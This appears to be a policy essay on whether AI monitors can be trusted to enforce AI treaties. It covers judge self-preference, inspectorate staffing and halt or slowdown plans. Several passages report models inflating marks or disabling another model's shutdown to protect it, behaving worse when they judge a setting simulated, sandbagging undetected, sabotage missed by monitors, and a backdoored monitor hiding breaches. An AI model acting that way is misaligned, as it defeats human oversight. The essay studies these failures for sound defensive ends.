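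Some of the favouritism that models seem to show towards their own answers is probably due to the difficulty of the problems. A judge that can't solve a problem may approve a wrong answer whoever wrote it, and its own wrong answers will mostly be to problems it can't solve. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing models of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, the preference nearly vanished on average, and 5 of 11 models showed none. On a broader multiple-choice test, 7 of the 11 still had a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

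A small preference wouldn't hide a flagrant breach, but it could decide which of two companies passes a borderline test. A regulator can measure the preference by having judges from every family mark answers from every family, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) did. Choosing a judge from an uninvolved company is simpler but may not be enough, since Goel and colleagues also found the bias between similar models from different companies.

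A model is even more lenient when it reviews its own work in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed ten models the same actions either as material from a user in a new conversation or as something the model itself had just done. In one experiment, comments hidden in a program had led a model to write insecure code. The model was five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared as its own earlier work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous step.

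Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce it. A regulator can avoid most of the problem by requiring every review to start in a new conversation. It should also test a monitor under working conditions, because Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was much weaker when models reviewed somebody else's work. A monitor that did well on a fixed set of examples could therefore do considerably worse when reviewing its own work.

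### When a bad mark means shutdown

A regulator's monitor will sometimes have to give a report that leads to another model's removal. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments from two Californian universities in which seven models often avoided causing another model's shutdown, though nobody had told them to prevent it. Each model worked for a fictional company and had to grade another model's performance or manage the files that contained it. If it did the job honestly, the other model would be shut down.

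All seven models protected the other model to some extent. Some raised its marks above the threshold for shutdown, edited a settings file to disable the shutdown, or copied the model to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when company files described a good working relationship with the other model. Some models inflated the marks only when they thought nobody was watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and refused the task, so a regulator would at least know that the report was missing.

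An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results for Gemini 3 Flash when it repeated the same experiment. Google may have altered the model in the meantime. A regulator could approve a monitor and find months later that the model sold under the same name behaves differently, unless the regulator had kept its own copy of the approved version.

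The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the protection given to the human and to the AI did not differ significantly. This makes loyalty among AIs a less likely explanation, though nobody has established the real one. Leniency toward humans and AIs alike would still be a problem in an inspector.

These were invented offices whose files explicitly mentioned both the friendship and the consequences. A regulator could leave such information out, ask the monitor only for the facts, and let an official or a simple program decide what action to take. That should help with routine marking but less with serious breaches, because a capable model reading about a forbidden training run could infer what would happen to the resulting model.

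### Tests that the model recognises

A regulator testing a developer's model before release would need the model to behave as it does in real use. Researchers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than normal, but the Claude incidents raise the possibility that a model will behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents in a simulation, with an impossible task and a tempting way to cheat. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

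The models in these results may be safe in the real world and careless only when they correctly recognise a simulation. Or they may treat a situation as a simulation whenever that excuses what they were going to do anyway, as Mythos 5 seems to have done on the real internet. An inspector can't tell which is true from the rate of harm in the simulation. Anthropic also warns that the rates are probably higher than ordinary tests would produce, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

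Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned it of misconduct this serious, and had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one, but says its tests probably still have other gaps. An outside regulator's tests would probably have more, because it would have less time and less access to the models. The regulator could make up for some of these gaps by also monitoring models in real use, though this finds a problem only after it has started.

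### Reasoning that gives less away

Many current monitors read a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. This reasoning can mislead, as Mythos 5's did, but it often reveals misconduct that the model's actions alone would not. A regulator couldn't count on the reasoning continuing to reveal misconduct.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. OpenAI has seen no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that evasion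 may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

Most of the evidence about evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. But monitorability also fell in the company's standard evaluations, according to the model's system card (OpenAI's technical report on it), which is quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the card calls the decrease "substantial". The forum post argues that within a year, monitoring of this kind will very probably be unable to do the job developers now give it.

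OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But a fall in flags is hard to interpret when monitoring has become less effective. Suppose the older model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80% of cases, producing 80 flags. If the newer model gets 40 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor working as before, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40%. OpenAI's other tests, of whether the model respects security limits and stays within its authority, support the view that Astra misbehaves less.

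A regulator would have to worry about whether people will be able to follow the reasoning of future models. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which can run its calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were less alarmed by Astra itself than by the prospect that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could not follow the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

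Governments could write such a standard into a law or treaty. Inspectors would find it far easier to check whether a model produces readable reasoning than whether that reasoning is complete. Developers would also give up some efficiency to comply, so each would want to know that its rivals were complying too.

### Three monitors with one blind spot

One remedy for an unreliable monitor is to use several and investigate whenever any of them raises an alarm. As with using several AI advisers, this helps less if the monitors miss the same things.

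Suppose that three monitors each miss 10% of breaches. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given breach is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. That blind spot covers 5% of breaches, and all three monitors miss every one of those. Each monitor also misses another 5% of all breaches at random, which is about 5.3% of the remaining 95%. The share that all three miss is

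0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

Out of 1,000 breaches, the three would miss about 50 instead of one. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot hardly helps:

| Number of monitors | Missed by all if independent | Missed by all with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

Meanwhile each extra monitor adds false alarms of its own.

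Real models do share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. This comes from a standard formula,

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

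where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18. With that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the figure above about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such question. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. A majority vote of the nine was right on 72.0% of questions, and the best single model was right on 71.8%.

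Spotting a breach is a different task from judging sentences, and people disagree on some of these questions. But Kohli found a similar result when the models compared the quality of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Its results suggest that a regulator benefits somewhat from using different models. Two judges that differed only in the random numbers used in their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

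Giving the monitors different evidence may help more. Any monitor that read Mythos 5's claims about a simulation might have believed them, whichever company built the monitor. A monitor that saw only the actions, or only the network traffic, couldn't have been misled that way. For kinds of breach it can foresee, a regulator can also measure how much the monitors' misses overlap by planting 200 breaches in ordinary records and counting those that no monitor catches. It should expect about ten if the monitors share the blind spot in the example, and probably none if their misses are independent.

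### What can a person check?

A regulator can rely less on a monitor's honesty if the monitor's reports are easy to check. The regulator could require every accusation to cite the exact log lines that support it. An official can then look up the lines in a few minutes, or a simple program can confirm that they exist and match what the report quotes. This works well against false accusations and invented evidence.

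Requiring a monitor to cite lines as evidence doesn't reveal violations it fails to report, since a report of "no violations" has no lines to cite. A regulator can address this by making the monitor account for everything, but only for rules that a machine can check by counting. For example, if a treaty requires a permit for every outside connection from a laboratory, the monitor could list each connection with its permit, and a program could compare the list with the network's own records to find omissions.

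Narrow models are another partial substitute. A classifier that looks only for attack commands can largely do without the monitored model's explanation of why an attack is harmless, and Anthropic's classifiers worked even when their only input was the model's actions. People can also test a classifier on thousands of examples of its single task. But it is weak outside that task. A cyberattack classifier, for example, would presumably miss an agent that falsified the results of a safety test without breaking into anything.

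Human auditors can check a random sample of the records a monitor has passed, but they will find common errors this way much more easily than rare ones. The four Claude incidents consisted of seven runs among 481 million transcripts, so auditors who read 100,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 0.15% chance of seeing even one of the seven.

A misaligned or backdoored monitor could mislead auditors by reporting accurately on almost every record and hiding a single breach. Nearly everything the auditors read would make the monitor look highly reliable.

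Auditors also have to understand what they read, though they can sometimes test a result instead of following the reasoning behind it. Recent work on automated research is encouraging on this point. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, working as an automated researcher, had found ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure in other models, including deception, without making the models less capable. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for methods from experienced human researchers.

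The improvements also appeared in safety tests that Claude had not seen while it worked, and on models more than four times larger. According to Anthropic's full account, they persisted in tests with Petri, a tool that questions a model over many turns to provoke bad behaviour. Someone who didn't understand the methods could still see that the scores had improved. A regulator could use AI in the same way to make its own monitors harder to fool, and judge the changes by how many planted breaches they caught.

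However, the scores are only as reliable as the tests. Anthropic uses a more elaborate version of Petri in its pre-release audits, which gave no warning about Mythos 5. Deception is also well suited to this approach because researchers can set up situations in which they know the truth and see whether the model tells it.

Nobody can check some of the findings a regulator would most want, because the truth is unknown and there is no way to test for it. A monitor might report that a series of permitted experiments had brought a laboratory within six months of developing a prohibited capability. It could cite every experiment accurately and two other models could agree with it, yet all three could be wrong because they had learned from the same mistaken papers. An official who found no error in the argument would not know whether it was sound or contained an error too subtle to notice. The regulator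 would then have to act on the model's judgement without verifying it, or set it aside.

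## Which governance functions could people keep doing?

People could keep most of the functions that an AI treaty needs, including negotiating it, visiting sites and punishing violators. They would have much more trouble reading all the text an automated laboratory produces, or judging a model that hides what it can do. People would need software for several other functions, but its mistakes would be fairly easy to find.

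### Five tests for a function

Five questions help to sort the functions:

1. How quickly must somebody act before the harm becomes irreversible?
2. How many cases are there, and how long does a person need for each?
3. Can a person check the result without repeating all the work?
4. What does an error cost if nobody notices it?
5. Does somebody have to give reasons for the decision and answer for it?

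People usually give a job to a machine because it must be done quickly or there is a lot of it. How much they need to trust the machine depends on whether they can check its results and how much harm an unnoticed error would do. Inspectors can correct a wrong count of chips by counting again, so they could use counting software from almost anyone. They would need more trust in software that looks for forbidden training runs, because they may never find out if it misses one.

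Accountability is a reason to keep a person in charge even where a machine would do the job well. A company that loses its licence can demand reasons from an official and challenge those reasons in court, and voters can remove the minister, but neither can hold a model to account in these ways.

The volume of work depends partly on how negotiators write the rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, achieves 40% of that in practice and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²² operations takes about 6,900 chip-hours and costs about $14,000, which many university departments could afford.

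The approval body might therefore receive many applications, but about 90 full-time reviewers could handle even 20,000 a year if each application took a day to review. Raising the lower threshold to 10²³ would exempt every run that costs less than about $140,000.

Speed is a bigger problem. With 10,000 of the same chips, a developer could reach 10²⁴ operations in just under three days. In a letter to Iran, the IAEA (2025) said it aims to detect within one month whether a state has diverted roughly enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Inspectors who visited an AI data centre once a month could arrive weeks after a forbidden run had ended. They might still find records of it, but by then the developer could have copied the model elsewhere.

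### What human inspectorates have managed

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images. In 2024, it covered over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

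Staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verify that states destroy their declared stockpiles, and inspect military and industrial sites, according to OPCW's *Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026). By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. New START had no international inspectorate, so American and Russian teams inspected each other's sites.

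| | IAEA safeguards | OPCW | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 858 (2022) | About 500 in the whole organisation | National teams of up to 10 inspectors |
| Yearly budget | €171.4 million for nuclear verification (2026) | Roughly €80 million | No shared budget |
| Inspections | Nearly 3,000 field verifications (2025) | 241 planned industry inspections a year before the pandemic | Up to 18 a year by each side, 328 in total |
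| Other main source of information | Cameras, seals, samples and satellite images | States' declarations | Satellites and more than 25,000 notifications |

The OPCW's 241 inspections covered about one in twenty of the industrial sites it could inspect. The IAEA is also selective. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), staff estimate how long a state would need to complete each possible route to nuclear material for a weapon. They group the routes by whether they would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer, and concentrate on the shorter routes and the most sensitive material. A team drafts the inspection plan for each state, several levels of management review it, and the deputy director general approves it.

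An AI inspectorate could set its priorities in the same way, but its staff would have to revise them more often. A developer with enough chips could switch them from permitted to forbidden work in an afternoon, while a state would need more than a week to build an enrichment plant.

The IAEA already uses AI to help its inspectors. By mid-2025 it had authorised deep-learning software for reviewing camera images at seven Canadian facilities, and it reports that the software substantially reduces inspectors' review time. Other software collects public information about nuclear activities for an analyst to validate. The agency has also introduced a chatbot that runs on its own computers, mainly for administrative work.

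Money is one reason for this. The number of field verifications has hardly changed since 2019, when the IAEA carried out 2,953. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) keeps the 2026 regular budget at the 2025 level, with no increase for inflation, although demand is growing. According to an EU statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, member states still owed €124.2 million in contributions, nearly a third of the year's total. IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) includes a plan to use AI to improve efficiency, and cites strained budgets and a rising workload. A government could come to depend on AI in this way even if people were able to do the work.

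The IAEA's worst recent failure had little to do with staff or software, because inspectors knew what they wanted to inspect in Iran but couldn't reach it. In June 2026 the agency's director general reported that it had stopped all field verification there in February. According to a 2026 resolution text from its Board of Governors, inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year. The member states on the Board then had to decide what Iran's refusal meant and how to respond.

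### Living at the data centre

Because a forbidden run could take only days, an AI inspectorate might want to station people permanently at the largest data centres. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, set a precedent. It let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile factories, and both sides did so for 13 years. The inspectors monitored the exits rather than the production line, and checked any shipment large enough to contain a banned missile.

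A rough staffing estimate for AI data centres needs several assumptions:

- The inspectorate covers the 50 largest sites.
- Each site has four posts that somebody occupies day and night: one at the gate, one in the control room, one for the sensors and one for patrols.
- A full-time inspector works 1,650 hours a year, so each post needs about 5.3 people (8,760 / 1,650).
- For every inspector, the organisation has as many other staff as the IAEA.
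- Each employee costs as much as at the IAEA, including equipment and travel.

The IAEA had 858 safeguards staff in 2022 and, according to an older agency brochure, over 275 inspectors, which makes about 3.1 employees per inspector. The 2022 safeguards budget was €178 million including voluntary contributions, or about €207,000 per employee.

| | Small scheme | Middle scheme | Large scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
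| Sites | 20 | 50 | 200 |
| Posts per site | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Inspectors living near the sites | 210 | 1,060 | 6,370 |
| All staff | 660 | 3,300 | 19,900 |
| Yearly cost | €0.14 billion | €0.7 billion | €4.1 billion |

The middle scheme needs about 21 inspectors per site, somewhat fewer than the INF Treaty allowed. It would employ nearly four times as many people as IAEA safeguards, but its yearly cost would be only about a quarter of the price of the chips in a single 100,000-chip data centre, at $30,000 each.

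These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The brochure's count of inspectors is old, and heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher one. Using the higher count would reduce the total staff by about a fifth. Engineers who understand AI hardware might cost much more than nuclear inspectors. Rival states might insist on their own people in every post, which would double the number of inspectors.

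Smaller sites would need visits instead. The IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications in 2023, or about 4.6 days each. The brochure's figures work out to about 51 field days a year per inspector. Inspectors presumably spend the rest of their time on preparation, analysis, reports, training and leave. At those rates, about 90 inspectors could visit 1,000 small data centres once a year.

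Hiring enough people is therefore feasible for a few hundred large sites. But inspectors at a data centre could not rely on watching the gate, as they could at a missile factory, because a stolen or forbidden model can leave through a cable. Resident inspectors could notice new equipment, a rewired network or a broken seal. They would need instruments to find out what the chips were calculating, and possibly AI to work out what the calculation was for.

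### Sorting the functions

Applying the five tests to an AI treaty gives roughly these results. The middle outcome covers ordinary software as well as AI that people can check or confine to a narrow task.

| Function | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | People can keep it | There are few decisions, and they involve choosing how much risk to accept |
| Negotiating | People can keep it | Governments have to own the promises they make |
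| Inspecting sites | People can keep it | Existing inspectorates do it, and the staff numbers are affordable |
| Interviewing staff | People can keep it | A few hundred interviews a year are manageable, and staff may confide in a person |
| Ruling on a suspected breach | People can keep it | Cases are few, and the accused state will demand reasons |
| Imposing sanctions | People can keep it | Sanctions can wait for days or weeks, and somebody must answer for them |
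| Hearing appeals | People can keep it | Only a small share of decisions reach this stage, and a fresh judgement is the purpose |
| Counting chips and operations | People with tools that need not be aligned | Inspectors can recount a sample and repeat the arithmetic |
| Triaging satellite images | People with tools that need not be aligned | Analysts can look at the flagged images and a sample of the rest |
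| Attributing an attack | People with tools that need not be aligned | AI can sort the records, and investigators can check the few that identify the attacker |
| Emergency cut-off | People with tools that need not be aligned | A fixed rule can impose a short stop, which people then review |
| Reading all the code and logs of an automated laboratory | Needs trustworthy AI | There is too much to read, and nobody sees what the reader leaves out |
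| Judging a model's capabilities | Needs trustworthy AI | A model can deliberately fail a test that people wrote and marked |
| Supervising AI agents as they work | Needs trustworthy AI | They can act in seconds, and a fixed rule misses unfamiliar kinds of breach |

Some of these entries are debatable. People can keep setting thresholds, but they may not do it well. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they deliberately set low limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats choosing rules that achieve a policy's aims as a separate problem from verifying compliance with them. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a council led by the United States and China would ultimately make that choice.

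A fixed rule can handle only part of the emergency cut-off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve enforcement when a verification mechanism could also shut down chips. That would protect a state from a rival that wanted to switch off its data centres without good reason, but approval could take too long during an attack. A treaty could let a fixed rule stop the chips for a day and require the parties to agree to any extension. Systems that can't safely stop, such as a hospital's network, would remain an exception.

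Inspectors could avoid having to judge a model's capabilities if they treated every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute as dangerous, however badly it did in tests. They would then only have to count the compute used in training, but the rule would ban some harmless models.

Similarly, a treaty that limited how much work a laboratory's AI agents did could keep the laboratory's code and logs short enough for people to read.

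The functions also depend on one another. Diplomats can keep control of sanctions, but they act on evidence that others collect. If an AI system read the laboratory's logs and reported a breach, the diplomats would be voting on a claim they couldn't check. A government might still describe this as a human decision because people cast the final vote.

### When people defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, or to stop looking for problems that the machine hasn't reported. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from an AI system or a human analyst.

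People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. People's reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. A one-day course on AI might therefore make a government's inspectors worse at overseeing it. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so professional inspectors might behave differently.

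Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

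Suppose inspectors behaved like these radiologists, and an AI system made 1,000 accusations, 50 of them false. The most experienced inspectors would reject about 23 of the false accusations, and the least experienced about 10. Either result is better than no review, but the inspectors would still approve about 27 to 40 false accusations, so their approval would give an accused state little reassurance.

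Relying on a machine can also make people less likely to notice what it misses. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Some also had an automatic aid that was usually right but failed to report a few events. Students with the aid noticed about 59% of those events, while students without it noticed 97%, even though both groups had instruments that showed the events. An inspector who relies on AI to flag suspicious records might become less alert in the same way.

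### What makes approval real?

Laws often require a person to oversee an algorithm without evidence that the person can do it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies also make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can defend an algorithm by citing the human reviewer, who gets the blame if something goes wrong.

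Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan. His criticism puts the burden of proof on governments that rely on human review, but it doesn't show that such review is always useless.

Poland's job centres provide an example of nominal review. From 2014, they used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. The program may usually have been right, but staff also cited a lack of time and fear of having to justify changes to their superiors.

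For approval to be more than a formality, the person giving it seems to need time to examine the case, information that doesn't come from the machine, and the power to refuse. A government can work out in advance what it would have to spend or give up to provide each of these.

An officer who needs 20 minutes to check the evidence for an accusation can handle 24 in an eight-hour shift. If the AI system produces 240 a day, the officer has two minutes for each and will probably approve most of them after reading a summary. The government can hire nine more officers or tell the system to send only the 24 most serious accusations. If it does neither, it is relying on the AI system, even if the procedure requires an officer to approve each accusation.

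Independent information is harder to provide. The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm a match before anybody acts on certain kinds of biometric identification, such as face recognition by the police. The second check helps if that person looks at the faces afresh, but much less if both people see the same computer-generated score. When a training violation is suspected, one officer could examine the power records and network traffic before learning what the AI system concluded. When a finding is drawn from millions of lines of logs, an officer may have no independent source to examine in time.

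On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had only minutes to assess the report, but he could doubt it without finding the fault because he had information independent of the system. He knew enough about nuclear strategy to expect a real attack to involve many more missiles, and he knew that the system was new. He reported a false alarm, and ground radar then showed no missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the false alarm. An official who oversees AI research might have no comparable expectation of what a real breach looks like.

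Whether officers use their power to refuse depends on what happens to them when they do. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation to a superior, officers will learn to approve. A treaty body could require the same short explanation for both, and protect officers from punishment for a reasonable refusal that turns out to be wrong. It could also let officers ask for more evidence, so that they don't have to choose between accepting an accusation and dismissing it.

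A government can test how useful its reviewers are by mixing 100 accusations it knows to be false with the real ones and counting how many of the false ones the reviewers reject. If they reject 90, the review is a substantial safeguard. If they reject only 10, the government should treat the function as one that AI performs alone, and move it to the last group in the table unless it can improve the review.

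Officers would approve only what the AI system reports, so they would also have to check some of the records it had cleared.

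## Does the dependence defeat governance-first plans?

Governance-first plans depend on trustworthy AI to very different degrees, mainly because they differ in how capable they let AI become. If a government enforces a halt, the most capable AI it has to deal with is roughly what exists already, but if it regulates superhuman AI, it has to keep up with systems that can outthink its officials.

| Kind of plan | Most capable AI in use | How long the plan has to work | Main uses of AI in governing |
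|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | About today's level | Possibly decades | Sorting records and images |
| Managed slowdown | As good as the best human experts | A decade or more | Watching other AI systems, advising governments, researching alignment |
| Deterrence between states | Whatever rivals will tolerate | As long as the rivalry lasts | Spotting a rival's dangerous project |
| Permanent regulation | Superhuman | Indefinitely | Anything that has to keep pace with other AI |

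### A halt that relies on existing AI

MIRI's draft agreement would stop developers from training much more powerful models while "preserving access to current, safe AI applications", as Scher and colleagues put it. To find hidden chips, they would combine supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity data, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. People can do all of this, using existing models to help sort what they collect.

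A defender of a halt can therefore reject premise 2, that governing advanced AI works only with AI labour. If the treaty keeps AI from speeding up, inspectors don't need faster AI to keep up. Existing models can be wrong and may have been tampered with, but inspectors would have years to learn their faults, instead of the few months they would have if newer models kept replacing them.

How well this defence works depends on when the halt begins. The draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. But training methods keep improving, and Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the ceiling to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect. In July 2026, agents could already break into another company's computers. If governments wait several more years, the AI they keep in use may be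 capable enough to deceive them.

The halt would also have to cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next contender would probably catch up within a couple of years.

A global halt might have to last for decades. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten years (0.95¹⁰) but only a 21% chance of surviving thirty. A secret project could also keep improving its AI while the inspectors used models from before the halt. After ten years, the violator might have AI that was very good at disguising the project's electricity use and inventing cover stories, and the inspectors could match it only by building AI that the treaty forbids.

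Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that advances in AI, or in how developers build it, could weaken the agreement. The dependence claim therefore has little force against a halt in its first years, but gains force if hidden research makes progress.

### Enough trust to begin with

Daniel Kokotajlo's team recommends a managed slowdown rather than a halt, in large part because a halt might collapse before anyone had made AI safe. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) introduces the team's Plan A, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario also lists a full shutdown as an option, which the team concedes "might even be better than Plan A".

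Kokotajlo explains the plan in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The two countries would declare their chips, ban the rapid automation of AI research, and publish the logs of the data centres that train the most advanced models. AI would advance until it matched the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and then stop while researchers worked on alignment.

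Plan A gives AI a large part in governing other AI. Several AI systems from different companies would monitor everything an AI did. Testers would train AIs to get past these monitors, and developers would strengthen the monitors whenever an AI succeeded. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a little of the scenario, adds in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that people would review anything suspicious. The data centres' outside connections would also be so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

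None of this requires aligned AI at the start. Kokotajlo expects the early systems to be somewhat misaligned, but developers would have years to change the training and check the results. He hopes the developers will produce AI that is honest in the situations people have tested, though perhaps not in every new one. He says "even non-robust alignment is great", because a vast workforce of such AIs could look for alignment that always holds.

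This reply disputes premise 3, that AI used for governing must be trustworthy. Governments could start with AI they trust a little, confine it to tasks where a human expert can recognise the right answer, and use the time gained to establish more trust. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a similar progression, in which increasingly aligned AI helps with "general governance" as well as alignment research.

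But the first steps may matter most, because the first AIs that researchers trust will help design the next ones, and a hidden fault in them could spread to their successors. According to Kokotajlo, people at MIRI expect the plan to fail at about this point, when officials approve AI that only seems aligned. He calls the risk that regulators will approve something dangerous "literally our number one concern", and puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at something like 15%.

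His main remedy is to make the logs public. An auditor who visits once a month might miss a violation or accept a bad explanation for it, for example if a company disguised the training of a superintelligence as harmless alignment research. Public logs would give rival companies a reason to expose one another, like opposing lawyers in a trial, and regulators would then rely less on any one source of advice. But the logs would be too long for people to read in full, so the rivals would have to search them with AI, and their systems could all miss the same violations.

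Plan A sets no date by which anyone must trust AI. If researchers haven't solved alignment, governments can extend the pause at human-level AI. Alexander gives several reasons they couldn't extend it forever. Agreements decay, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Better chips and training methods might eventually let someone build dangerous AI on a university department's hardware. Either country might also have hidden some chips.

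The team calculates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. According to Alexander, a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. An estimate like this depends heavily on how much faster research goes with more chips. Suppose a project with all the world's chips would need two months. If speed is proportional to the number of chips, the secret project would need

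2 / 0.015 ≈ 133 months, or about 11 years.

If speed rises only with the square root of the number of chips, it would need

2 / √0.015 ≈ 16 months.

*Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they still have "substantial uncertainty".

A secret project could also learn from everything that open projects published. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather restrict the sharing of research and keep Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient method and could each use it in secret.

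Kokotajlo's more general answer is that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could build superintelligence in two years should expect the large companies, with far more chips, to do it in months if there is no deal. This is a good reason to prefer Plan A to an open race, but it doesn't make hidden projects easier to find.

The plan depends on trustworthy AI more directly for its political support. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo's team relies on forecasting AIs to provide the political will for difficult policies. These AIs would advise voters, politicians and the media, and the team hopes they could convince people that the policies would work. Kokotajlo mentions an experiment in which Claude was more likely to recommend a better-paid job if the employer was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. He says the difference wasn't huge, but that such a bias could have a real effect across millions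 of conversations.

The dependence claim describes Plan A fairly accurately but doesn't refute it, because Plan A uses governance to gain time for alignment, not to replace it. The plan still depends heavily on whether the first monitors are good enough.

### Deterrence without a treaty

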